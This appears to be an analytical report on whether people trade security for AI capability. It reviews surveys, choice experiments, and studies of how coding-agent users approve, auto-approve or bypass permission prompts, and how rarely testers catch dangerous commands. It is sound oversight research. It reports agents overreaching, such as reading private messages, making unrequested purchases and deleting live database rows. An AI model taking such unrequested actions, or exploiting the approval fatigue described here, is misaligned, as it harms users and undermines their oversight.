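Sixty per cent of respondents still reported blocking agents from making system changes without approval, and 63% reported rarely or never letting agents run entirely on autopilot. These answers suggest that this group, at least, was not generally willing to give up protection for speed.

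Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), which had 30,903 responses, is larger but less relevant, because its question on trust concerns the output of AI tools. Of those who answered it, 48% trusted the output when they could easily verify it, 16% trusted AI for low-risk tasks only, and 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. Stack Overflow reports that 87% had "some level of trust", up from 31% the year before. That figure includes those who trust AI only for low-risk tasks, so it does not mean that most developers would trust an agent with their passwords. As Our World in Data notes, the respondents are not a random sample, because frequent users of Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey.

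### Whether organisations check before they deploy

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of respondents said their organisation had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools" before deploying them, up from 37% in 2025. The 64% was made up of 40% who reported periodic reviews and 24% who reported a single assessment. According to AB magazine, the 804 respondents came from 92 countries and included top executives, academics and cybersecurity leaders from the public sector and civil society.

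About a third of respondents' organisations had no process for checking their AI tools. Most respondents, 87%, identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. At least 23% must therefore have identified this risk while their own organisation had no such process. Some of those organisations may not have deployed any AI yet, and others may have chosen not to wait for a check. But an organisation that never examines a tool accepts an unknown risk, and it is not knowingly trading security for capability unless someone has told it about a particular weakness.

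Having a process does not guarantee a safe choice. The insurer could assess a coding agent, find that hostile web pages can hijack it, and deploy it anyway because it saves so much work. That is the trade the other surveys try to measure, but the insurer would still answer yes to the World Economic Forum's question. It would also be counted in the 64% if it rejected the agent or deployed it without internet access.

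The question also covers only tools that the organisation itself deploys. An employer could check them all thoroughly while half its staff used others through personal accounts. The 24% who assess a tool only once could miss risks that later updates add. To find out how often organisations knowingly accept a weakness, researchers would have to ask them whether they had ever deployed an AI tool that failed its security assessment, what safer product they had turned down, and why.

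## Experiments on what people give up for data protection

Surveys can show that people dislike a risk, but not how much they would give up to avoid it. Experiments come closer to measuring this because researchers vary what people must give up for protection and record which option they choose. Most of the experiments on AI tools concern privacy rather than security. In two recent ones, people placed a substantial value on data protection, while in older field experiments they often gave it up for very little.

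### How choices become prices

In a discrete-choice experiment, participants choose repeatedly between hypothetical products that differ in several features, including price. The researcher works out what each feature is worth to people from the price differences they accept or refuse, without asking them directly.

In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), Zou, who works at the company Profound, used this method in June 2026 with 1,999 US adults who use AI assistants. Each participant made six choices between two hypothetical monthly plans and could reject both. The plans differed in price, whether human reviewers read the conversations, whether the provider trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

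A statistical model called a conditional logit gives each plan a score:

V = β_review × Review + β_train × Train + β_ads × Ads + β_price × Price

Review is 1 if people read the conversations and 0 if they do not, and Train and Ads work in the same way. Each β is a coefficient that the researcher estimates from the choices, and it is negative if the feature puts people off. The probability that a participant picks plan A over plan B is

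P(A) = exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B))

Two plans with equal scores each have a 50% chance. The further A's score rises above B's, the closer its chance gets to 100%.

Researchers convert a coefficient into money by dividing it by the price coefficient. Suppose human review lowers a plan's score by 0.45 and each extra dollar per month lowers it by 0.04 (invented figures). Human review then lowers the score as much as a price increase of 0.45 / 0.04, or $11.25 a month, so people would pay that much to avoid it. If participants choose erratically, all the coefficients shrink by the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same.

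### What users of AI assistants would pay

| Feature | Value per month | For non-sensitive tasks | For highly sensitive tasks | Main reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | Roughly the same | Roughly the same | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 | 16% |
| Price | – | – | – | 38% |

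Participants would pay nearly four times as much to keep people from reading their conversations as to keep the provider from training on them, although public debate and regulators focus on training.

A private plan, with neither human review nor training, is worth $14.17 a month more than a plan with both ($11.20 + $2.97). In Zou's estimates, a one-dollar difference in price changes the chance that someone picks a plan by only about one percentage point. Roughly 54% would therefore pick the private plan if it cost $10 more, which is $4.17 less than the protections are worth, and 49% would if it cost $15 more, which is 83 cents too much. For highly sensitive tasks, the two protections are worth $19.59 together, so most people would pick the private plan even at $15 more.

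These values are averages, and some participants may care far more than others. Zou left out the choices in which people took neither plan, so the figures describe users who would accept one of the two. Because participants could pick the expensive plan in the survey without paying for it, the results could also make protection look more valuable than it is.

### Concern without action

More than 80% of Zou's participants were concerned about how providers use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Researchers call this mismatch between stated concern and behaviour the privacy paradox. About 60% of participants did not know whether their assistant trained on what they typed.

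*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mismatch among 300 American users of ChatGPT. Of these users, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average they doubted that their own would stay private. Even so, 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because someone who wants advice about a symptom has to describe it, and may want the advice more than they dislike sharing the symptom.

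Zou argues that the gap is "an information problem, not a preference problem". The evidence comes from a regression (a statistical comparison that holds other measured differences constant) of how many of five protections, such as using temporary chats or deleting their history, each person had used. People who knew whether their assistant trained on conversations had used 0.34 more protections than those who did not, while each additional point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more. The oldest users were about half as likely as the youngest to know, but concern was similar at every age.

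The comparison favours knowledge partly because the two are measured in different units. Users either know the policy or don't, whereas their concern can vary by four points. A four-point difference in concern is associated with about 0.67 more protections, twice the figure for knowledge. The protective behaviour could also be the cause of the knowledge, because a user who opens the settings to turn off training will learn the policy there. The model explains only 18% of the variation in protective behaviour.

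Preferences may explain more than Zou allows. If the average user values a ban on training at $2.97 a month and her time is worth $60 an hour, she should spend no more than three minutes a month on getting one. She could be sincerely concerned and still not think it worth looking for the setting.

### A known chance of a leak and a vague one

People who know about a danger may still not know how likely it is. Economists call this ambiguity, and use the word risk when the odds are known. For example, if drawing a red ball means a loss, drawing from a bag of 100 balls is a risk when 30 are known to be red. The draw is ambiguous when the bag could hold anywhere from 10 to 50 red balls. The insurance developer faces ambiguity because she doesn't know how often an attacker could hijack her agent.

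Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, compared the two conditions in an experiment with 610 people and small, real payments. Participants first gave personal details, then chose between two baskets of products in a simulated online shop. The standard basket earned them 20 coins. A basket personalised by an AI system earned them 35, but required them to submit data that might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm. A leak raised a later price by 30 coins. Fifty coins were worth a dollar, so participants who chose the personalised basket earned 30 cents more but risked a 60-cent price increase.

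The researchers told half the participants that the chance of a leak was 30%, and the other half that it was between 10% and 50%. Within each half, one group risked a leak of demographic data (age, gender and income range) and another risked a leak of preference data, such as their attitude to risk. A third group submitted demographic data but faced no risk of a leak. Instead, a lottery with the same odds decided whether they paid the extra 30 coins, so any difference between this group and the other two should come from feelings about the leak, not the money.

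With a 30% chance of losing 30 coins, the AI basket was worth 35 − 0.3 × 30 = 26 coins on average, compared with 20 for the standard basket. Even with a 50% chance, it was worth 20. People who cared only about their average winnings therefore had no reason to refuse the AI basket.

| What the participant risked | Chose AI, 30% chance | Chose AI, 10–50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Surcharge by lottery, no leak | About 50% | 56% |
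| Leak of preference data | About 50% | 42% |
| Leak of demographic data | About 50% | 34% |

When participants knew the odds, the threat of a leak had no detectable effect. Half refused the AI basket, but just as many refused when they faced only the lottery, which suggests they disliked gambling rather than losing privacy. When the odds were vague, both kinds of leak made people more likely to refuse, and the difference between the two could be due to chance.

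The participants who took the AI basket at known odds meet the conditions for a knowing trade better than almost anyone in the surveys. They knew the probability and size of the loss, and gave up a safe alternative for a better result. But they risked only cents, at odds that favoured them, and the "leak" only gave their data to an algorithm inside the experiment.

Erlei and colleagues suggest that vague odds make people pessimistic. A participant who assumed the worst, a 50% chance of a leak, would expect to gain nothing from the AI basket, so even a slight dislike of leaks would be enough to reject it. At a known 30% chance, that dislike would have to be worth at least six coins. This explanation is incomplete, because participants did not avoid the lottery when its odds were vague, so the pessimism would have to arise only when a leak was at stake. Participants reported feeling more betrayed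 by a leak than by an unlucky draw, which could be part of the reason.

In earlier work by Acquisti and Grossklags, cited by Erlei and colleagues, people instead put a lower value on their information when they were unsure who would receive it and why. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, concludes from an online field experiment that uncertainty about risk explains the apparent paradox of worried people disclosing their data. In the shop experiment, uncertainty made people hold back. The results may differ because the shop stated the danger on the screen, whereas an uncertain danger in ordinary life is easy to ignore.

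If the result with the AI basket carries over to agents, better information would not always make people more careful. A developer who has heard only that agents "can be hijacked" might refuse to use one, then accept it once the vendor publishes a figure for the risk. Her choice would be better informed, but it would expose her employer to a risk she had avoided when she knew less.

#### Bids for a guarantee

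In a second round, participants could also bid for a label that ruled out a leak. The computer drew a random price between 0 and 30 coins, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at the drawn price. Under this rule, the best strategy was to bid what the label was worth to them, because the bid determined only whether they bought it, not the price. The label could not be worth more than 15 coins, the difference between the two baskets, because anyone could take the standard basket for free.

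People who had chosen the AI basket bid 17.7 coins on average, while the others bid 13.6. Erlei and colleagues had predicted the reverse, because those who accepted the danger had shown that it bothered them less. The researchers interpreted the high bids as strong demand for certainty about data protection.

The bids are weaker evidence about privacy. The lottery groups, who faced no leak, bid about as much for the equivalent guarantee, so participants were paying to avoid a gamble of any kind. The scale also ran from 0 to 30, so a confused participant who chose the middle would have bid 15. The changes after the first round are better evidence, because people who learned that their data had leaked raised their bids by about three coins, while people who lost the lottery barely changed theirs.

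Victims of a leak were also much more likely than other participants to choose the AI basket in the second round. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may become resigned to leaks. But only participants who chose the AI basket in the first round could suffer a leak, so the difference arises partly because people who take a gamble once tend to take it again.

### Why older experiments found so little willingness to pay

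In *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, which first circulated in 2017, Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) observed thousands of MIT students as the university introduced a digital wallet. The students said they cared about privacy but gave up private data for convenience, small incentives or reassuring but irrelevant information. The random order in which the wallets appeared affected which one they adopted, often against their stated preferences. Erlei and colleagues also summarise a 2012 field experiment by Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch, in which many shoppers would not pay a modest premium to a seller that asked for less sensitive data.

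The results differ partly because the participants faced different choices. Zou's plans listed human review beside the price, as one of only four features. A student setting up a wallet wanted it to work, and privacy was one of many considerations. *Designing Consent*, a more recent field experiment with cookie banners (the notices that ask visitors to accept tracking), suggests that such details matter a lot. Users accepted all cookies more than half the time, and they shifted strongly towards whichever options took fewer clicks. A choice experiment removes the extra clicks, so it measures what people want when protection takes no effort.

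The older experiments also offered a different kind of protection. Erlei and colleagues point out that their own label guaranteed complete safety, that the loss followed within minutes, and that anyone could calculate it. A more private shop or wallet only partly protects against a harm that may come years later or never. People may reasonably pay less for that even if they value privacy just as much.

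In the MIT study, small incentives sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' details. That situation resembles the insurance developer's more than Zou's plans do. People's willingness to pay for their own privacy may be a poor guide to how much they care about other people's.

The studies also conflict over whether information would help. Athey and colleagues, whose study is older but has the stronger design, found that telling students more about the privacy trade-offs did not stop them from going against their stated preferences. Zou found only that people who already knew more had done more to protect themselves. Both findings could be right if knowing one's own provider's policy is more useful than a general explanation of trade-offs. Testing this would require an experiment that tells some users the policy and not others.

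### Experiments that offered a more capable tool

Neither Zou nor Erlei and colleagues tested a trade-off between capability and security. Zou's plans all offered the same abilities, and the AI basket in the shop experiment was worth more money but could not do anything new. Both studies also concern privacy rather than attacks on the tool.

A few experiments, mostly in medicine, have tested how people trade a tool's performance against privacy. Wang, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health*, asked 957 patients at a Chinese hospital to choose between hypothetical chatbots. The patients would pay ¥9.92 (about $1.40) more a month for a chatbot that was always right than for one that was right 60% of the time. They would pay only ¥0.84 (12 cents) more to stop it from collecting background information, an amount too small to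 distinguish from zero.

On those figures, accuracy was worth about 12 times as much as privacy. But the comparison is between the largest possible improvement in accuracy and a mild intrusion, since the chatbot would collect only questions and answers. The participants were also patients at a gynaecology department, who had an obvious need for correct advice. Wang and colleagues recruited them in the winter of 2022–23, when few people had used a capable chatbot.

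Other medical studies show a similar order of priorities. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 27 studies covering 30 uses of AI. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30. By a count from their tables, 14 of the uses involved a privacy feature, and it came last in eight, four of them from a single study. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, an Australian experiment, used the time women waited for their results to measure what they would give up. According to Zhang and colleagues, respondents would wait longer for a more accurate AI, but would not wait any longer to have their data used only for their own care.

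People may accept more intrusion for a diagnosis than for a faster way to write software. They already expect hospitals to hold their records, and a missed cancer would harm them more than a late billing program. All 27 studies also used hypothetical choices. *Harnessing discrete choice experiments to elicit preferred configurations of trustworthy AI* applies the method outside medicine, to people who advise farmers on crops. The choices vary a tool's accuracy, precision, price and rules on who owns the data.

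Tran and colleagues studied access closer to what agents need, asking ChatGPT users whether they would open their email, search history or device to a chatbot in return for a premium subscription worth $200 a month. On a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100, the average answer was 25 for email, 27 for the device and 37 for search history. When the offer was more personalised answers instead of the subscription, the average for email was 17. Tran and colleagues conclude that Americans are not willing to make this trade.

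That conclusion goes too far, because the answers varied widely around the averages and some users would probably accept. The offer was also for "priority access to new features", with no mention of what the chatbot could do with the email. Someone who refuses that might agree if the tool could use the access for a specific task, such as sorting three hundred unanswered complaints.

Greater autonomy also makes an agent more capable, and *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) varied both autonomy and the use of personal data. Participants were less concerned about privacy, and trusted the agent more, when its freedom to act depended on the risk than when it had no autonomy. Full autonomy made no significant difference. Participants gave their opinions of one agent and did not have to choose between a more capable agent and a safer one.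 In *Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context* (2026), business users preferred agents that gave them more control, such as clearer information about the agent's reasoning and data sources. The researchers plan a further experiment on data privacy and governance.

None of these experiments varied how well a tool resists attack. A choice experiment could do so by offering developers agents that differ in how long they can work unattended and in the yearly chance that an attacker hijacks them. The ratio of the coefficients on these two attributes would measure how much unattended working time developers would give up for a lower risk of hijacking, without converting either into money.

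Suppose, again using invented figures, that each extra hour of unattended work raised an agent's score by 0.14 and each extra percentage point of yearly risk lowered it by 0.35. Developers would then need 2.5 more hours of unattended work to accept one more point of risk. If one agent could work alone for eight hours with a 2% risk and another for one hour with a 0.5% risk, the first agent's extra hours would add 0.98 to its score and its extra risk would subtract 0.53, so about 61% of developers would choose it.

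The researchers could tell some participants the exact risk and others only a range, to see whether vagueness deters developers as it deterred the shoppers. They could also vary whether the developer or her employer's customers would bear the loss, to see how much that changes how much security developers would give up for a more capable tool.

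## How coding-agent users handle permission prompts

The makers of coding agents can record how users respond to permission prompts, but not why. The companies with the best records also sell automatic reviewers that would answer the prompts for users, so they stand to gain if human approval looks weak.

### How approval changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

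Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic suggests that these users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving every action to watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That may improve the work, but there is little evidence that the interruptions protect security. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Users also commonly interrupted because they had all the help they needed, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. These five reasons account for 68% of interruptions. None is about a dangerous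 action, though some of the corrections may have been. Interrupting can stop a long edit halfway, but it comes too late if the agent has already sent a file.

The Decoder, a technology news site, summed up the same figures by saying that experienced users grant agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often. These users still let about 91% of turns run without interruption. The averages don't show whether the users who auto-approve are the same ones who interrupt.

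The rise in auto-approve could have happened without individual users changing their minds. People who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, and some may have wanted it to run unattended from the start. Newcomers may also take a while to find the setting. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, compared with 2.1% for differences between activities such as planning and testing. Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their first session to tell how much of the rise comes from users changing their habits and how much from other users leaving.

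Supervision was also lighter on harder tasks. Among customers who build their own software on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving steps one by one becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If so, people supervise least where the agent can do the most for them, as they would if they were trading security for capability. But little of this activity was dangerous. Anthropic's model, which made all of these estimates, classed only 0.8% of actions as irreversible.

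### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but a careful user would also approve nearly all of them, because nearly all the actions are safe. If five of every 10,000 prompts concerned a dangerous action, someone who refused exactly those five would approve 99.95%. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex approves about 99% of requests, and boredom cannot explain its rate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the reviewer judged the other 720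 and refused seven. Claude Code's users therefore refuse a larger share of requests than the reviewer does, although the two products send different actions for approval. The approval rate does not show whether users refuse the dangerous actions.

Users are much more critical of plans, and reject 39% of those that Claude Code submits for approval. They evidently read the plans, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. The insurance developer might reject one because she wants to move the customer table before the billing table, which has nothing to do with security. The contrast is still evidence that agent users aren't careless about everything. It also fits a finding by Wu and colleagues. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved some kind of action without close review, close to the 67% among other developers. People seem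 to concentrate on the code, where their judgement improves the result.

The 97% also leaves out prompts that never appear because users have turned them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule, which lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad. If those are percentages of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, but if they are percentages of rule-writers, about a quarter of all users have such a rule. The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

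Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. In this figure, someone who once clicked the button for a harmless command counts the same as someone who always works with permission checks off.

A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. This is better evidence of regular behaviour, but the share of users who work that way may differ. If 10% of users ran 30 sessions a week, all in bypass mode, and the other 90% ran 10 sessions a week with checks, bypass mode would make up 25% of sessions.

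Trębacz and colleagues report that frequent prompts lead users to switch to Full Access, write rules that are too broad, or approve commands they do not fully understand. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a "sizable minority" of users had allowed every command that starts with the word "python". OpenAI's employees presumably know more about agents than most people do, so ignorance of the general danger is unlikely to explain all of these rules.

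### Rules in public settings files

UpGuard (2026), a company that sells tools for managing cyber risk, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Each file lists what the agent may do in one project without asking.

| What the agent may do without asking | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Delete files | 22.2% |
| Download from or upload to any web address | 21.3% |
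| Send code changes to GitHub | 19.7% |
| Run any Python program | 14.5% |
| Run any JavaScript program through Node.js | 14.4% |
| Open a command shell and run anything in it | 2.6% |

Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule forbidding anything. An action that no rule mentions normally triggers a prompt, so a developer who forbids nothing can still decide each case herself.

These files are probably not typical. Developers normally keep such files out of shared projects, and UpGuard presumes these were published because they contained no passwords. Their owners may be less careful than most, or may be working on hobby projects with little to protect. UpGuard does not say how it found the files. In describing its own sample of Claude Code instruction files, *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) notes that GitHub's code search returns at most 1,000 results per query, ranked by relevance. If UpGuard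 used that search, it would have had to combine many queries to collect 18,470 files, and they would not be a random sample.

The files also don't record whether the agent ever used a permission, whether it ran in a sandbox, or what the developer knew. Claude Code proposes many of the rules. When a user keeps approving similar actions, it offers to stop asking about them, and the rule it suggests may cover far more than the user has approved. The insurance developer might accept such an offer after the tenth run of the same billing test, which would let the agent run any Python program it writes from then on. Her settings file would look the same as that of a colleague who had considered the danger and typed the rule by hand.

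UpGuard concludes that many developers "prioritize convenience over long-term security", which suggests they made a choice. That is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that they have "inadvertently" exposed themselves to attack. Its press release, *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026), overstates the data. About a fifth of the files allow deletion, and about a fifth allow uploads and downloads, but neither permission amounts to unrestricted access. A developer with several projects may also have contributed several files, so the share of files may differ from the share of developers.

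Anthropic counts users who have a broad rule anywhere, whereas UpGuard counts projects. If each project had an independent 14.5% chance of containing the Python rule, 54% of developers with five projects would have it in at least one. This difference in units could explain why Anthropic's figures are higher, though broad rules may also have become more common between the two studies.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

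Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous request in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automatic reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that it had allowed, so adding them as a second check on auto mode would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

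At that rate, human approval offers very little protection. Suppose again that five prompts in 10,000 are dangerous. A user who refuses 3% of all prompts would refuse about 300. If she noticed danger no more often than the testers did, those 300 would include, on average, fewer than one of the five dangerous prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, however, and may have assumed that nothing in the test environment was worth protecting. Practitioners say they take more care at work than on personal projects and less care inside a sandbox, so the testers might have caught more on their own machines. The bank experiment by Redmiles and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much having something to lose matters. If it multiplied the testers' odds of refusing by 2.3, the factor found in that experiment, they would have caught about 27% of the commands, still far below 89%.

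Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This suggests habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. Habituation during the session also cannot explain why about 83% of testers missed the command when it appeared near the beginning.

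People do much better when they know what to look for. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports results from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Over more than 40,000 runs, the average player caught about two-thirds of the threats. The game warned players about threats, and about 34% of the commands they saw were dangerous, far more than in real work. Some players caught the threats by refusing almost everything. Only 20.8% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

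The players chose to play and saw different commands from the testers, so the two success rates are not directly comparable. But the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the testers' misses came from not looking for threats. The players were looking and still missed a third of the threats, which suggests that lack of knowledge would remain a problem even if everyone looked.

Reading permission prompts carefully is less worthwhile when threats are rare. If reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds, a player who faces a threat in every third prompt spends about 30 seconds reading for each threat, while a developer who faces one in 2,000 spends more than five and a half hours. By Herley's reasoning about security advice, the developer would be right not to read the prompts unless the loss to her from a threat outweighed that time.

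Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

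This result depends on how sessions were flagged. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, 24 in each group did serious harm, and the safety systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto-mode ones, including all the harmful ones. The harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode, even though auto mode had prevented no harm. The systems might flag more auto-mode sessions because those run longer and contain more actions. Users may also choose manual approval for their most delicate work, where a mistake can do more damage. Without the number of flagged and unflagged sessions in each mode, the comparison is weak support for auto mode. The experiment is stronger evidence because it gave people and the reviewer the same commands.

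Automatic review performs worse on less obvious cases. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, it missed about nine (17%). Anthropic wrote then that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, switching to automatic review is "arguably a regression". This is compatible with the later experiment because few people in it were careful. After the August report, Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepted that constantly asking users to confirm actions does not work, but he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

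### Why people's own rules protected them least

If people cannot keep reading permission prompts, they might do better to decide in advance what an agent may do. Ting Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 American adults, none of whom worked in software. Everyone supervised the same simulated assistant through a day of emails, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

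One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI reviewer approved some actions and sent the rest to the participant. People in the third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Design | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked |
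|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Participants' own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules stopped the least overreach. The difference between them and the group that approved every action was still statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but their difference from automated review was not.

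The main reason is that most of the rules only postponed the decision until the agent tried to act. The 35 participants wrote 140 rules and set 114 of them to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Of the 245 overreach actions in this group (seven per person), "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of them.

The "ask" rules explain why writing rules did not help. Writing rules made things worse because this group approved overreach more often when asked. If they had refused it as often as the people who were asked to approve every action, they would have blocked about 150 of the 245 actions, or 61%, slightly more than the first group.

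One possible explanation is that the rules had already blocked the actions people most objected to, leaving more acceptable ones for the prompts. That cannot explain the whole difference, because even counting the actions settled by rules, 60% of all overreach in this group went ahead, against 40% in the first group. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so those with the weakest protection did not realize anything was wrong. The experiment compared whole designs, and participants were not asked for their reasons, so it cannot show why the groups differed.

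"Ask" was a reasonable choice for most categories. For example, a user who forbids all spending cannot book the taxi she needs, but if she allows it, she may end up paying for the lounge. But no task in the simulation required private information, so "never" would, without interfering with any task, have blocked both attempts to read it. Only 10 of the 35 chose "never", while 23 chose "ask", perhaps because they could not know what the tasks would require.

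Some participants also approved actions that they had said, before the simulation, the assistant should never take. Such actions came up in 56 prompts, and participants approved 24 of them. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount, so these participants knew what they were approving. But the actions were imaginary, and people welcome some overreach. For example, nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, although nobody had asked for it.

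The automated reviewer in this study detected overreach better than the table suggests. It sent all seven overreach actions to the participant, who approved nearly half of them. If it had blocked every action it sent to the participant, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions that the tasks required. Claude Code's auto mode blocks such actions itself, at least at first, which is one reason the two studies give such different impressions of automated review.

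### Earned trust, habituation or a knowing trade

The first of three interpretations is earned trust, meaning that users relax because the agent has proved reliable. Among Anthropic staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. It is sensible to supervise an agent less closely when it makes fewer mistakes.

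This kind of trust is a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters, though. If each session carried a 1 in 2,000 chance of serious harm, about 69% of people would get through 750 sessions without seeing any. A good record also provides no evidence about how an agent handles prompt injection if the agent has never read a malicious page.

Trust and habituation are also hard to tell apart. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% from their first tenth of reviews to their last. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

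Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation, because reviewers who merely trusted the agents more would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But comments are an imperfect measure of inspection, since better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. However, approvals were much more closely related to each reviewer's own experience than to the date, which would be surprising if the agents were simply improving. The researchers had no direct measure of the code's quality, and reviewing code differs from answering a permission prompt, which usually appears in the middle of other work.

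Habituation to warnings is well established outside AI. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment in which people heeded permission warnings on mobile devices much less after three weeks. The decline was slower when the warnings kept changing in appearance. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) describes how the brain's response to an image weakens as the image repeats. A review, *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, cites a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures.

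People can also become habituated to a security warning they have never seen. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments on how people who have learned to ignore everyday notifications also ignore security warnings that look similar, even if they can consciously tell the two apart. This could explain why so many of Anthropic's testers missed the dangerous command early in the session, as they may have brought the habit from years of clicking through other dialogs. It would also mean that an agent's routine prompts make users more likely to ignore its rare important ones, because they all look alike.

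Yan's results fit habituation less well. The people who answered the most prompts approved the least overreach, whereas habituation or an exhausted compliance budget should have made them the most permissive. However, eighteen prompts in about eleven minutes may be too few to cause either effect, and the groups differed in other ways.

Habituation also cannot explain why people turn prompts off, because someone who no longer notices them has no reason to look for the setting. Users have to choose bypass mode deliberately, and one of the command-line options that starts it has "dangerously" in its name. Users who start a quarter of sessions this way have had a general warning, and they could have used the prompts or a sandbox instead. That comes close to meeting the first two conditions for a knowing trade, although users who have had a general warning may not understand what the agent could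 do with a particular password.

The records do not show whether these users wanted capability or only convenience. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted Claude Code's auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypass mode. This suggests the engineers wanted convenience, but the account comes from a customer and appears in Anthropic's own announcement. Some users may turn off prompts only on a disposable machine that holds no passwords or customer records, where doing so gives up little security.

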